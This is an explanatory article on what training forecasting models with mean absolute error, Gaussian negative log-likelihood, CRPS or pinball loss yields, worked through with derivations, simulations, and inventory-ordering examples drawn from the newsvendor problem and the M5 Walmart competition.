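# Point forecasts trained on mean absolute error and probabilistic forecasts: what each gives a decision-maker and what switching costs

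## What absolute error and log-likelihood each ask a model to learn

A point forecast of a numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity price or next month's sales, is a single number with no statement of its uncertainty. A probabilistic forecast is a distribution over the values the quantity might take. A model can express that distribution as a formula with a mean and a variance, a set of samples, or a list of quantiles, which are the values below which the outcome falls with given probabilities.

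*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, by Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), describes a single point prediction as the standard approach when a model predicts a quantity. Classification models usually produce a probability for every class by default. *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey by Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), lists users who need more than one number. Health authorities planning hospital capacity need to know how high case counts might go, and financial risk managers care more about the tail of the distribution than its middle.

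The meaning of a model's output depends on its loss function, the score that training reduces over many examples with known outcomes. According to *Halo* (Cataldo, 2026), the two most common losses in deep learning for time series are mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of that difference, ignoring sign. Both compare one number with one outcome. Other losses compare a whole distribution with one outcome, so a model that minimises them must also estimate how far off its forecast may be.

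### Why absolute error leads to the median

Fix one input, and suppose that the outcome Y for that input varies from occasion to occasion. Write F(x) for the probability that Y comes out at or below x. A model that returns x has an expected absolute error of E|Y − x|. Now raise x by a small amount. Whenever the outcome lies below x, which happens with probability F(x), the error grows by that amount. Whenever the outcome lies above x, which happens with probability 1 − F(x), the error shrinks by the same amount. Per unit of movement, the expected error therefore changes by

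F(x) − (1 − F(x)) = 2F(x) − 1.

This derivative is negative where F(x) is below one half, zero at the median, where F(x) equals one half, and positive where F(x) is above one half. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the same expression formally by splitting the integral for the expected error at x and differentiating each part. For squared error, the derivative is 2(x − E[Y]), so the best single answer is the mean.

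The condition 2F(x) − 1 = 0 depends only on how often outcomes fall on each side of x, not on how far away they fall. Suppose two train journeys both have a median of 40 minutes, but one nearly always takes between 38 and 42 minutes while the other takes anything from 30 to 90. A model that minimises MAE learns to return 40 for both.

The errors on the erratic route stay larger however long the model trains, but the model has no output that shows this. The user sees only the MAE on a test set, averaged across all routes. An MAE of six minutes would overstate the typical error on the steady route and greatly understate it on the erratic one.

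### The forecaster who always says 0.05

The median is also easy to mistake for something else, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) simulates a case where this mistake produces an absurd ranking. The simulation generates the daily value of a volatile asset by squaring a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each day, the variance of that distribution equals 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the asset's value the previous day.

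Three forecasters predict the value one day ahead, 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts the true conditional mean, which here equals that variance. The "optimist" always predicts 5 and the "pessimist" 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician (true conditional mean) | 0.97 | 5.07 |
| Optimist (always 5) | 4.35 | 22.73 |
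| Pessimist (always 0.05) | 0.96 | 7.61 |
| Best possible answer under each score | 0.86 | 5.07 |

A forecaster who ignores the market has a slightly lower absolute error than one who knows everything about it that can be known in advance.

The derivative explains the result. On a day when the variance is 1, its long-run average, the asset's value is the square of a standard normal draw. Its mean is 1, but it falls below 1 on about 68% of such days, because a few large values pull the mean up. At a forecast of 1 the derivative is therefore about 2 × 0.68 − 1, or 0.37, so a lower forecast would have a lower expected error. The expected error falls from 0.97 at the statistician's forecast of 1 to 0.86 at the median, 0.455, then rises to 0.96 at the pessimist's forecast of 0.05. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median, 0.455 times the variance, would have an expected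 error of 0.86.

Squared error ranks the three forecasters as expected because it rewards the statistician's answer. Other common measures rank them less sensibly than absolute error does. The pessimist also scores best on absolute percentage error, and the optimist scores best on relative error, which divides each miss by the forecast instead of the outcome. Gneiting concludes that a request for a "best prediction" is meaningless unless the person asking discloses the score in advance or names the feature of the distribution they want.

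A model trained on MAE learns to predict medians, which, unlike means, can't be summed to forecast a total when the quantities are skewed. A holder of the simulated asset who summed a year of perfect median forecasts would expect less than half of the true average total.

In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a later simulation in which all the forecasts use the same information. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a skewed distribution whose shape depends on a known state, and used different features of that distribution as forecasts. The true mean had the lowest root mean squared error (7.58, against 7.75 for the median), and the true median had the lowest MAE (5.00, against 5.09 for the mean).

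The 0.9 quantile did badly on both measures, with 12.46 and 9.79, but it was by far the best on the quantile loss for that level. This loss, also known as the pinball loss, applies a penalty of 0.9 per unit when the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it falls short. The same argument about small movements of x gives a derivative of F(x) − 0.9, which is zero at the 0.9 quantile. A modeller can therefore train a model towards any quantile by changing the two penalties. MAE is the special case with equal penalties, up to a factor of two.

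### Scores for a whole distribution

Training a model to forecast a distribution requires a score that rewards honest forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) is the standard treatment. A scoring rule takes a forecast distribution and an outcome and returns a number, where lower is better. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that outcomes follow the distribution G minimizes their expected score by forecasting G. It is strictly proper if no other forecast achieves that minimum.

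A score can penalise both inaccuracy and vagueness and still fail this test. One that statisticians have used to choose between models adds the squared error of the stated mean to the stated variance. If a forecaster believes that the outcome has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and states that mean, her expected score is 400 plus the variance she states. She minimises it by stating a variance of zero. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under this score, every forecaster does best by turning a probabilistic forecast into a point forecast.

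Absolute error has a milder defect. When it is applied to the median of a forecast distribution, the true distribution gets the best expected score, but so does every other distribution with the same median. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it does not constrain the spread of the forecast. Fishkov and colleagues make the same point about squared error.

The most widely used strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. When the forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (Gaussian NLL):

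NLL = log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2π).

The last part is a constant, which many authors drop. The log σ term penalizes vague forecasts, since it rises with the stated standard deviation. The squared term penalizes the miss, measured in units of that standard deviation, so a miss of 20 adds little to the loss if the forecaster stated a standard deviation of 40, but a lot if the forecaster stated 4.

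To see where the two charges balance, suppose that the outcomes for some input have true mean m and true variance v. The expected NLL, without the constant, is

log σ + (v + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²).

The best μ is the true mean m, whatever σ is. When μ = m, the derivative of the expected Gaussian NLL with respect to σ is 1/σ − v/σ³, which is zero when σ² equals the true variance v. A model that minimises the Gaussian NLL should therefore learn the true mean and variance for each input if it is flexible enough and has enough data.

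The calculation doesn't require the outcomes to follow a bell curve. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a forecast-scoring software library, notes that the same formula, doubled and called the Dawid–Sebastiani score, is proper for any forecast with a finite mean and variance. But those are the only features of the forecast that the formula uses, so it is insensitive to skewness and to the weight of the tails.

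The other strictly proper rule in wide use is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term of the CRPS is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome. On its own it would favour forecasts with no spread, and the subtracted term corrects for that. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) equivalently describes the CRPS as twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Training on the CRPS therefore fits all the quantiles together, while training on MAE fits only one.

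For a normal forecast there is a closed formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative function,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

Gneiting and Raftery print it with the opposite sign, because they treat scores as rewards.

### One outcome, three stated spreads

Suppose a model forecasts 100 and the outcome is 120. The absolute error is 20 regardless of the forecast's stated uncertainty, but the two probabilistic scores depend heavily on that uncertainty.

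| Stated standard deviation | Size of the miss in stated standard deviations | Gaussian NLL, without the constant | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 9.6 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 20.7 |

At a stated spread of 5, the NLL is the sum of 1.6 for vagueness and 8.0 for surprise. The two parts are 3.0 and 0.5 at a spread of 20, and 4.4 and 0.03 at a spread of 80, where vagueness makes up nearly the whole score. Both the NLL and the CRPS are best at a spread of 20. The NLL is far higher for the overconfident forecast (spread 5) than for the vague one (spread 80), whereas the CRPS is higher for the vague one.

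The NLL and the CRPS disagree because they respond differently to very small and very large stated spreads. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the surprise term in the NLL grows without limit. At a stated standard deviation of 1, the NLL is 200 and the CRPS is 19.4. The CRPS cannot rise above 20 as the spread shrinks further, because the CRPS of a forecast with no spread equals its absolute error, which is 20 here. Doubling a spread that is already too wide adds at most log 2, about 0.7, to the NLL, whereas the CRPS of a very wide forecast grows in proportion to its width.

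A single outcome is little evidence of whether 20 was the right spread, so the scores should be compared on average. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the stated mean is correct, halving the stated standard deviation raises the expected NLL by 0.81 above its minimum, while doubling it adds 0.32. The expected CRPS rises by 0.05 for halving and 0.09 for doubling.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that the CRPS favours forecasts that are too narrow over ones that are too wide in every family of distributions that differ only in scale. The logarithmic score does the opposite for the normal, Laplace and exponential families, but not for the inverse gamma. Both scores are still proper, since the true distribution is the best forecast under each. But real models never match the true distribution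 exactly, and the choice of score affects whether their forecasts end up too narrow or too wide.

The choice of score also changes how forecasters rank. Buchweitz and colleagues found that, among ten leading entries in a public collection of Covid-19 death forecasts, switching from the logarithmic score to the CRPS moved one entry from sixth to second and another from fourth to eighth. Forecasters with wide distributions generally did at least as well under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS.

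The logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasts that are confident and wrong, which gives someone who would suffer badly from false confidence a reason to prefer it. The heavy penalty is also a weakness, because one extreme outcome or faulty record can dominate an average over thousands of cases.

The logarithmic score is also harder to interpret than the CRPS, which is in the units of the outcome. A CRPS of 12 on a sales forecast means 12 units of sales and can be compared with an MAE. An NLL can be negative, and converting the data to thousands changes it by a fixed amount. A value such as 3.5 is informative only when compared with another NLL on the same data.

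The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the value that occurred, whereas the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards probability placed near that value.

### Moving from MAE to a Gaussian NLL changes two things

MAE and MSE are themselves log-likelihoods in disguise. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at its centre μ and falls away exponentially on both sides at a rate that a scale b governs. Its negative log-likelihood is

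log(2b) + |y − μ| / b.

If the Laplace scale b is the same constant for every input, only the absolute error term in the NLL varies with the forecast, so minimising the NLL is the same as minimising MAE. Berzal derives this result and its Gaussian counterpart, in which minimising the NLL with a constant variance is the same as minimising MSE. A modeller who chooses MAE has in effect assumed Laplace noise of the same size for every input, without stating that size.

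The typical size of the errors is easy to recover once the outcomes are known. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) gives the best-fitting Laplace distribution for a set of observations, which is centred on their median and has a scale, b, equal to their mean absolute deviation from that median. The MAE on a test set is thus a single estimate of spread for all inputs. A model with a second output for b estimates the spread for each input separately. Statisticians call data heteroscedastic when the spread differs from one input to another, as it does between the two railway routes.

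Replacing MAE with a Gaussian NLL therefore adds a forecast of the spread, which is usually the purpose, and also moves the central forecast from the median to the mean. This move has no effect when the outcomes are symmetric, but for the simulated asset it more than doubles the forecast, from 0.455 to 1 on a day when the variance is 1.

The mean is also more sensitive to outliers than the median. Suppose the past outcomes for some input are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Laplace and Gaussian fits are both centred at 10, with a scale of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.4 respectively. Changing the 12 to 112 widens the fits to a scale of 21.2 and a standard deviation of 41. The Laplace centre stays at 10, but the Gaussian centre moves to 30, which is not close to any of the five observations. If the 112 is a typing error, the shift makes the forecast worse. If it is a real event and the user will pay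 for the total, 30 is the right figure for planning and 10 is far too low.

| Training score | Central forecast it leads to | What the model learns about spread |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Median | Nothing it can state |
| MSE | Mean | Nothing it can state |
| Laplace NLL with a scale output | Median | Mean absolute deviation, for each input |
| Gaussian NLL with a variance output | Mean | Variance, for each input |
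| Quantile loss at several levels | Median, if 0.5 is among the levels | The gaps between the chosen quantiles |
| CRPS | Whatever centre the fitted distribution has | As much of the distribution as the model's chosen family can match |

A team that is content with its median forecasts and only wants to add a spread can therefore use the Laplace NLL, which still targets the median. Where neither the Laplace nor the Gaussian is the obvious choice, Cataldo recommends fitting both and comparing their NLLs on validation data. Both NLLs must include their constants, because dropping log 2 from the Laplace and ½ log(2π) from the Gaussian would shift them by different amounts.

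The table shows what a model learns if training succeeds. A network learns in gradual steps, and dividing the squared error by σ² changes the size of those steps from one example to the next. Some of the fitting experiments below show the side effects.

### Calibration, sharpness and two sources of uncertainty

A stated spread is useful to a decision-maker only if it is accurate. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 80% prediction intervals, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them, and the share that does is called the intervals' coverage. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) loosely describes calibrated forecasts as ones that users can take at face value.

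The usual check of calibration covers all probability levels together. For each past case, one computes F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome y. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up near 0 and 1, outcomes have landed in the tails too often, and the stated spreads are too narrow. If they bunch in the middle, the spreads are too wide.

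A forecast can be calibrated without being very informative. Gneiting and Raftery suggest the smoothed record of past 4 July maxima as a reference forecast for Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July. Issued every year, this forecast is calibrated by construction, but it uses no information from that year's weather charts. It lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the forecast distributions. Gneiting and Raftery say the aim of probabilistic forecasting is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a narrow distribution in the wrong place is worse than a wide one.

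Training on a proper scoring rule rewards both qualities, but it guarantees calibration only if the model's family of distributions contains the true one. For example, on a day when the simulated asset's variance parameter is 1, its value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A model that minimised the Gaussian NLL perfectly would predict both correctly, but it would also assign a probability of 24% to negative values, which cannot occur. Its 80% interval would be too wide, containing 91% of outcomes, and its upper tail would be too thin, with almost 4% of outcomes exceeding its 99th percentile.

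Wessel and colleagues found a similar failure in real data. They fitted models of UK wind speeds that ranged from simple parametric formulas to neural networks able to generate distributions of any shape, and none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the loss function improved calibration for extreme winds but worsened it somewhat for ordinary winds. They also cite an earlier observation that a model can achieve a lower proper score with forecasts that are more informative but somewhat miscalibrated. A good average NLL or CRPS is therefore no substitute for checking coverage on hold-out data (data not used in training).

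A variance output is also limited in what it can represent. Fishkov and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible noise in the data-generating process, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. More training examples reduce only the epistemic part. For any proper score, a forecast's expected score splits in the same way, into the score the true distribution would get and an excess that measures how far the forecast is from that distribution.

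A single network's variance output learns to match the scatter of the training outcomes around its central forecast, so it mostly reflects noise. For an input unlike anything in the training data, no examples have corrected the variance, so it may be unjustifiably small.

A common remedy is to train several networks separately on the same task, as an ensemble, and use their disagreement to estimate ignorance. The total variance is the average of the variances they predict plus the variance of their means. Suppose five networks each predict a standard deviation of 5. If their means on a familiar input are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the combined standard deviation is 5.2. If their means on an unfamiliar input are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, it is 28.7, nearly all of it from disagreement that no single network's output could show. This ensemble requires five training runs instead of one.

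### Entering a point forecast in a CRPS ranking

The logarithmic score cannot rank a point forecast. Such a forecast puts all its probability on one number and gives zero density to every other, so any miss has an infinite penalty. The CRPS can score a point forecast because the two draws X and X′ are always equal, which makes the subtracted term zero and leaves the absolute error, |x − y|. Gneiting and Raftery therefore recommend the CRPS for comparing point and probabilistic forecasts directly.

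The comparison treats the point forecast as a distribution with no spread. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation σ, a point forecast at the true median has an expected CRPS of 0.80σ, while the true distribution has 0.56σ. Both forecasts have the same center, so the 29% reduction comes entirely from including the correct spread.

By the same formula, even a normal forecast with a poorly estimated spread has a lower CRPS than the point forecast, provided its centre is right and its standard deviation is no more than 2.8 times the true value. A lower CRPS than a model trained on MAE is therefore weak evidence of better central forecasts, and one has to compare the MAEs as well.

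Benchmarks routinely score a point forecast as a distribution with no width. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a continuously updated comparison of time-series foundation models, large networks that forecast new series without retraining. It uses this scoring when a method supplies only point forecasts.

A method can rank well on point error and poorly on CRPS. In a comparison of twelve methods on ten datasets, TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on root mean squared error, 3.30, but an average rank of 9.20 on CRPS, close to the simple statistical baselines. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to poor calibration. You can't tell from a CRPS rank alone whether a method's forecasts had a badly estimated spread or no spread at all, so readers also need to know whether each method produced point forecasts or distributions.

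One can also give every point forecast a distribution before scoring it. Gneiting and colleagues do so with isotonic distributional regression. From the pairs of forecasts and outcomes, they find the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, under the constraint that a higher point forecast never receives a lower distribution. That average is the "potential CRPS" of the point forecasts.

In the simulation, the true mean, the true median and the 0.9 quantile all had a potential CRPS of 3.52, although their MAEs ranged from 5.00 to 9.79. The CRPS values match because the technique uses only the order in which a forecast ranks the cases, and all three forecasts rank them in the same order.

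Biegert and colleagues describe other ways to build the distributions, such as pooling forecasts issued at successive times or taken from neighbouring places, but they prefer isotonic regression because it requires no tuning. The word "potential" matters because the technique fits the distributions to the same outcomes it uses to score them, so the result describes what a user could have extracted from the point forecasts with hindsight. To get such distributions in advance, a user has to fit them on past forecasts and outcomes and rely on the errors continuing to behave as they did.

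## Ordering stock: when the spread of demand changes the order

A shop that orders stock before it knows demand can lose money by ordering too little and missing sales, or by ordering too much and paying for goods that nobody buys. The simplest version of this decision, with one product, one order and no chance to restock, is called the newsvendor problem. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (Pury, 2025) dates the problem to 1888.

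Pury notes that forecasting methods in this field usually produce point forecasts, although a distribution would help planners more. Suppose a shop holds ten units of a product that sells one unit a day on average. A planner using a point forecast would expect the stock to last ten days. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, Pury's formula gives a 17% chance that the shop runs out within seven days.

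### The best order is a quantile of demand

Let Cu be the cost of each unit short and Co the cost of each unit left over. Suppose the shop plans to order q units, and write F(q) for the probability that demand is at or below q. One more unit would go unsold with probability F(q), which costs Co. With probability 1 − F(q) it would meet demand that the shop would otherwise have missed, which saves Cu. Per extra unit, the expected cost therefore changes by

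Co F(q) − Cu (1 − F(q)) = (Cu + Co) F(q) − Cu.

This is zero when F(q) = Cu/(Cu + Co), a level that inventory planners call the critical ratio. The best order is the demand quantile at that level.

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) derives the same result by integration and also gives the expected extra cost of ordering the wrong quantity. This cost is (Cu + Co) times the area between F and the critical ratio, from the best order to the actual one. The area is very small when the two orders are close, so small ordering errors add little cost.

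Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, Cu is 9 and Co is 1. The critical ratio is 0.9 and the best order is about 138. On average, the shop then has 40 units left over and is 1.4 short, for an expected cost of about 53. If it orders the median, 100, it averages 12 units left over and 12 short, for an expected cost of about 120. Ordering 130 gives an expected cost of 55.

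Both orders use the same central forecast, so the whole saving comes from knowing the spread. Even a badly estimated spread helps. If the model wrongly estimates a standard deviation of 10, the order is about 113 and the cost about 79. If it estimates 90, the order is 215 and the cost 115, barely less than the cost of ordering the median.

The saving also depends on how unequal the two costs are. In the table below they always add up to 10, so ordering 100 costs 120 in every row.

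| Cost per unit short | Cost per unit left over | Critical ratio | Best order | Expected cost of best order | Saving over ordering 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 100 | 120 | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 108 | 116 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 125 | 84 | 30% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 138 | 53 | 56% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 149 | 31 | 74% |

When an unsold unit costs the shop as much as a missed sale, the median is the best order. The shop could use the full distribution to estimate its expected loss, but it would still order the same amount. When the two costs differ and demand is normal, ordering the best quantity instead of the median reduces the expected cost by a fraction 1 − exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance between the two orders in standard deviations. This fraction depends only on the critical ratio, so if two products have the same unit costs, the shop saves the same percentage on both,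 but less money on the one with steadier demand.

Shops rarely know exactly what a shortage costs them. *Choice under uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, gives the example of a baker whose bagels cost 10 cents to make and sell for $1.50. A missed sale loses $1.40 of profit, so the critical ratio is about 0.93. If demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should bake about 618 bagels. But the chapter also cites studies of a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of a stockout, such as customers who don't return, were almost twice the lost revenue. If that held for bagels, each shortage would cost about $4.40 and the baker should make about 661. A baker with the whole demand distribution can recalculate the order immediately when the estimated cost of a shortage changes.

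### A safety margin from past errors

The shop can do all this with a point forecast, because it can measure the spread from the model's past errors. It collects past forecasts for periods outside the training data, subtracts each forecast from the demand that followed, and finds the 0.9 quantile of these errors. It then adds that quantile to every new forecast. If the errors keep the same distribution from one order to the next, this gives the best order, whatever the shape of the distribution.

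A shop can also set the margin from a short record of past errors. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating their standard deviation from only 20 of them raises the expected cost from 53 to about 54.

Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, describes an ordering system built on point forecasts that won the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, which scored entrants on the costs resulting from their orders. Entrants placed weekly orders for 599 store-product pairs over six weeks, with a two-week wait for delivery. Each lost sale cost 1.0 and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2, which implies a critical ratio of about 0.83. Szabłowski trained a tree-based model to forecast the next three weeks of demand, then used the two costs to convert the forecasts into a target stock level. The result shows that point forecasts can support a very competitive ordering system,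 but a contest between whole systems can't isolate what a forecast distribution would have added.

Margins based on past errors can be too small. According to *Choice under uncertainty*, calculated prediction intervals are often too narrow, partly because they leave out the risk that the forecaster chose the wrong model or that conditions will change.

When an order must last several weeks, forecast errors can add up, because errors in neighbouring weeks tend to have the same sign. If each of three weekly errors has a standard deviation of 30, the standard deviation of their total is 52 when they are independent and 90 when they are perfectly correlated. The shop should therefore measure its errors on three-week totals. A separate distribution for each week would not be enough, because it contains no information about the correlation between weeks.

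### Where one margin fails

A shop that adds the same margin to every point forecast is assuming that demand for every product has the same spread. Suppose it sells two products, each with a mean demand of 100, but with standard deviations of 10 and 50. The costs are 9 and 1 as before. The 0.9 quantile of the pooled errors is about 42, so the shop orders 142 of each.

| | Steady product | Erratic product | Average |
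|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ordering the median | 40 | 199 | 120 |
| Cost with one pooled margin | 42 | 98 | 70 |
| Cost with the correct spread for each | 18 | 88 | 53 |

The pooled margin achieves about three quarters of the possible saving on average, but for the steady product it is slightly worse than no margin. The same figures apply to a single product whose demand has a standard deviation of 10 for half the year and 50 for the other half.

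A shop can compute separate margins by product or season if each group has enough past errors. This gets harder as more factors affect the spread. A new product has no past errors, and a promotion in a holiday week may have few precedents. A model that outputs a spread for each input can learn from similar cases across all products.

Forecasts trained on MAE fail in a different way for slow sellers. *Error measures*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives three Poisson demand series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. All three have a median of zero, so a model that minimises MAE forecasts zero for each, even though the best orders differ when Cu = 9 and Co = 1.

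| Mean demand | Median | Best order | Cost of ordering the median | Cost of the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 2.70 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 5.40 | 1.67 |

A pooled margin would be one unit for every product, which is right only for the middle one. All three have the same forecast, so the forecast can't be used to tell them apart.

The problem here comes more from training on absolute error than from point forecasting in general. A model trained on squared error would forecast the means, and a shop that assumed demand followed a Poisson distribution could calculate all three best orders from them.

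### Training a model to forecast the order

The newsvendor cost of an order is the pinball loss at the critical ratio, multiplied by Cu + Co. At the 0.9 level, each missing unit adds 0.9 to the loss, so an order of 138 and a demand of 150 give a loss of 10.8. Multiplying by Cu + Co, which is 10 here, gives 108, the cost of 12 missing units at 9 each.

A shop that trains a model on the pinball loss at its critical ratio is therefore minimising its own ordering costs. If ordering a unit too many costs the same as ordering a unit too few, this is equivalent to training on MAE. It is a simple case of training on decision costs, which researchers have also tried in electricity markets.

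Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* that supply-chain managers value this approach because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution. They name Amazon and the Chinese retailer JD as users.

Estimating a quantile without assuming a distribution can be less precise when data are scarce. Given 100 observations of demand that really is normal, the 0.9 quantile has a standard error of about 5 if the forecaster reads it directly from the data, and about 4 if she calculates it from a fitted mean and standard deviation. At the 0.99 quantile, the standard errors are about 11 and 6, because very few observations fall near that level.

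A model trained at a single quantile level shares one of the weaknesses of a point forecast, because it returns only one number. If the baker decides that shortages cost $4.40 each, a model trained for the 0.93 quantile can't supply the new order. Many forecasters therefore train for several levels at once. Quantiles fitted separately can cross, so that the forecast for the 0.95 quantile lies below the forecast for the 0.9. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a neural network that produces a whole quantile curve, which can only rise.

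Sales records make any of these methods harder to train because they omit the demand that remains after a shop sells out. Szabłowski treated weeks without stock as missing data. Ye and colleagues, who work at the Chinese online platform Meituan, keep records affected by stockouts and split each one in two.

Suppose the shop sold out at 60 units, the current model's 0.6 quantile. Demand was at least 60, so the chance that it was below the 0.9 quantile is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75%. The loss function therefore gives a weight of 0.75 to a demand of 60 and 0.25 to a very large demand. The same rule applies in reverse to promotions, which push sales above underlying demand.

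Ye and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is proper if the weights are correct and if stockouts and promotions are unrelated to demand after accounting for the model's inputs. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the weights come from the model that is still in training and popular products sell out more often. The paper reports that the method outperforms existing ones and that inventory simulations and live tests support it.

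### The M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 covered both point and probabilistic forecasts of the same sales. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten US stores. Entrants forecast the next 28 days for 42,840 series, which ranged from single products in single stores to the total across all stores.

In *The M5 Accuracy competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report on the point-forecast track they organised, which drew 5,507 teams. They scored forecasts on squared error because many of the series are mostly zeros, and absolute error would have rewarded forecasts close to zero when the aim was to forecast average sales.

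Only 415 teams beat the best benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales with more weight on recent days. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than the benchmark's. Four of the five prize-winning teams trained their models with likelihoods designed for counts or for data with many zeros, although they submitted only point forecasts.

These improvements were mostly in forecasts of aggregated sales. The 50 best teams beat the benchmark by 40% on average for total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products. Stores order individual products, so even with the best forecasts their orders had to allow for nearly as much uncertainty as with the benchmark.

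The M5's uncertainty track required entrants to forecast nine quantiles for each series, from 0.005 to 0.995, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) describe in *The M5 uncertainty competition*. The organisers scored the forecasts with a scaled pinball loss. *Choice under uncertainty* notes that, surprisingly, the prediction intervals had their intended coverage. Minimize Regret's *Approach to Estimate Uncertainty Distributions of Walmart Sales* (2021) describes an entry that ranked sixth of 909 overall and first for individual products in individual stores. The entry used the negative binomial distribution, which allows more spread than the Poisson, and simulated many possible sales paths.

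Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, used the M5 data to test how well a good point forecast can be turned into a probabilistic one. They took the winning entry from the accuracy track, grouped past cases with similar forecasts, and used the actual sales in each group as the forecast distribution. This let the margin vary with the size of the forecast. They compared the result with the winner of the uncertainty track for individual products in individual stores.

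| Quantile level | Loss of the converted point forecast | Loss of the uncertainty-track winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.451 | 0.444 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 4% |
| 0.835 | 0.607 | 0.585 | 4% |
| 0.975 | 0.218 | 0.182 | 20% |
| 0.995 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 57% |
| Average of all nine | 0.356 | 0.336 | 6% |

On average, the converted forecast did better than two of the five leading uncertainty entries at this level, but it was worse than all five at the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles. The entries used different underlying models, so the gap doesn't come only from how Januschowski and colleagues added the spread. Still, a shop with a critical ratio near 0.83 would lose little by starting from a good point forecast. A shop that wants to meet all demand at least 97.5% of the time has more reason to train a model for those quantiles.

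### Costs and profits in recent studies

Pinball loss at nine levels is not the same as inventory cost. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, calculated inventory costs for 28,903 of the M5 product series, where about 60% of daily sales figures are zero. They compared four probabilistic methods and several weighted combinations of them, with each shortage costing 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a leftover unit. They measured forecast quality with a version of the CRPS for counts, where lower is better.

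| Method | Forecast score | Cost at 4 to 1 | Cost at 9 to 1 | Cost at 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.129 | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 |
| Negative binomial | 1.235 | 67.1 | 97.5 | 132.4 |
| Simple average of the four methods | 1.186 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 |
| Weights chosen for the best score | 1.161 | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 |
| Weights chosen for the lowest cost | 1.195 to 1.751 | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 |

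The Poisson forecasts had the best score of the four individual methods and the lowest cost of all at 4 to 1. At 19 to 1, they cost 6% more than the cheapest combination and left the shop short by about twice as many units as the other individual methods. This is probably because the Poisson's upper tail is too thin for these products, which hardly matters until the order depends on the 0.95 quantile.

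The combination with the lowest cost at 19 to 1 had by far the worst score. But a low cost and a good score don't always conflict. When Wang and colleagues chose weights that balanced the score against leftovers and shortages, they got a score of 1.123 and a cost of 121.9. The gains over a simple average were modest, at most 2.4%.

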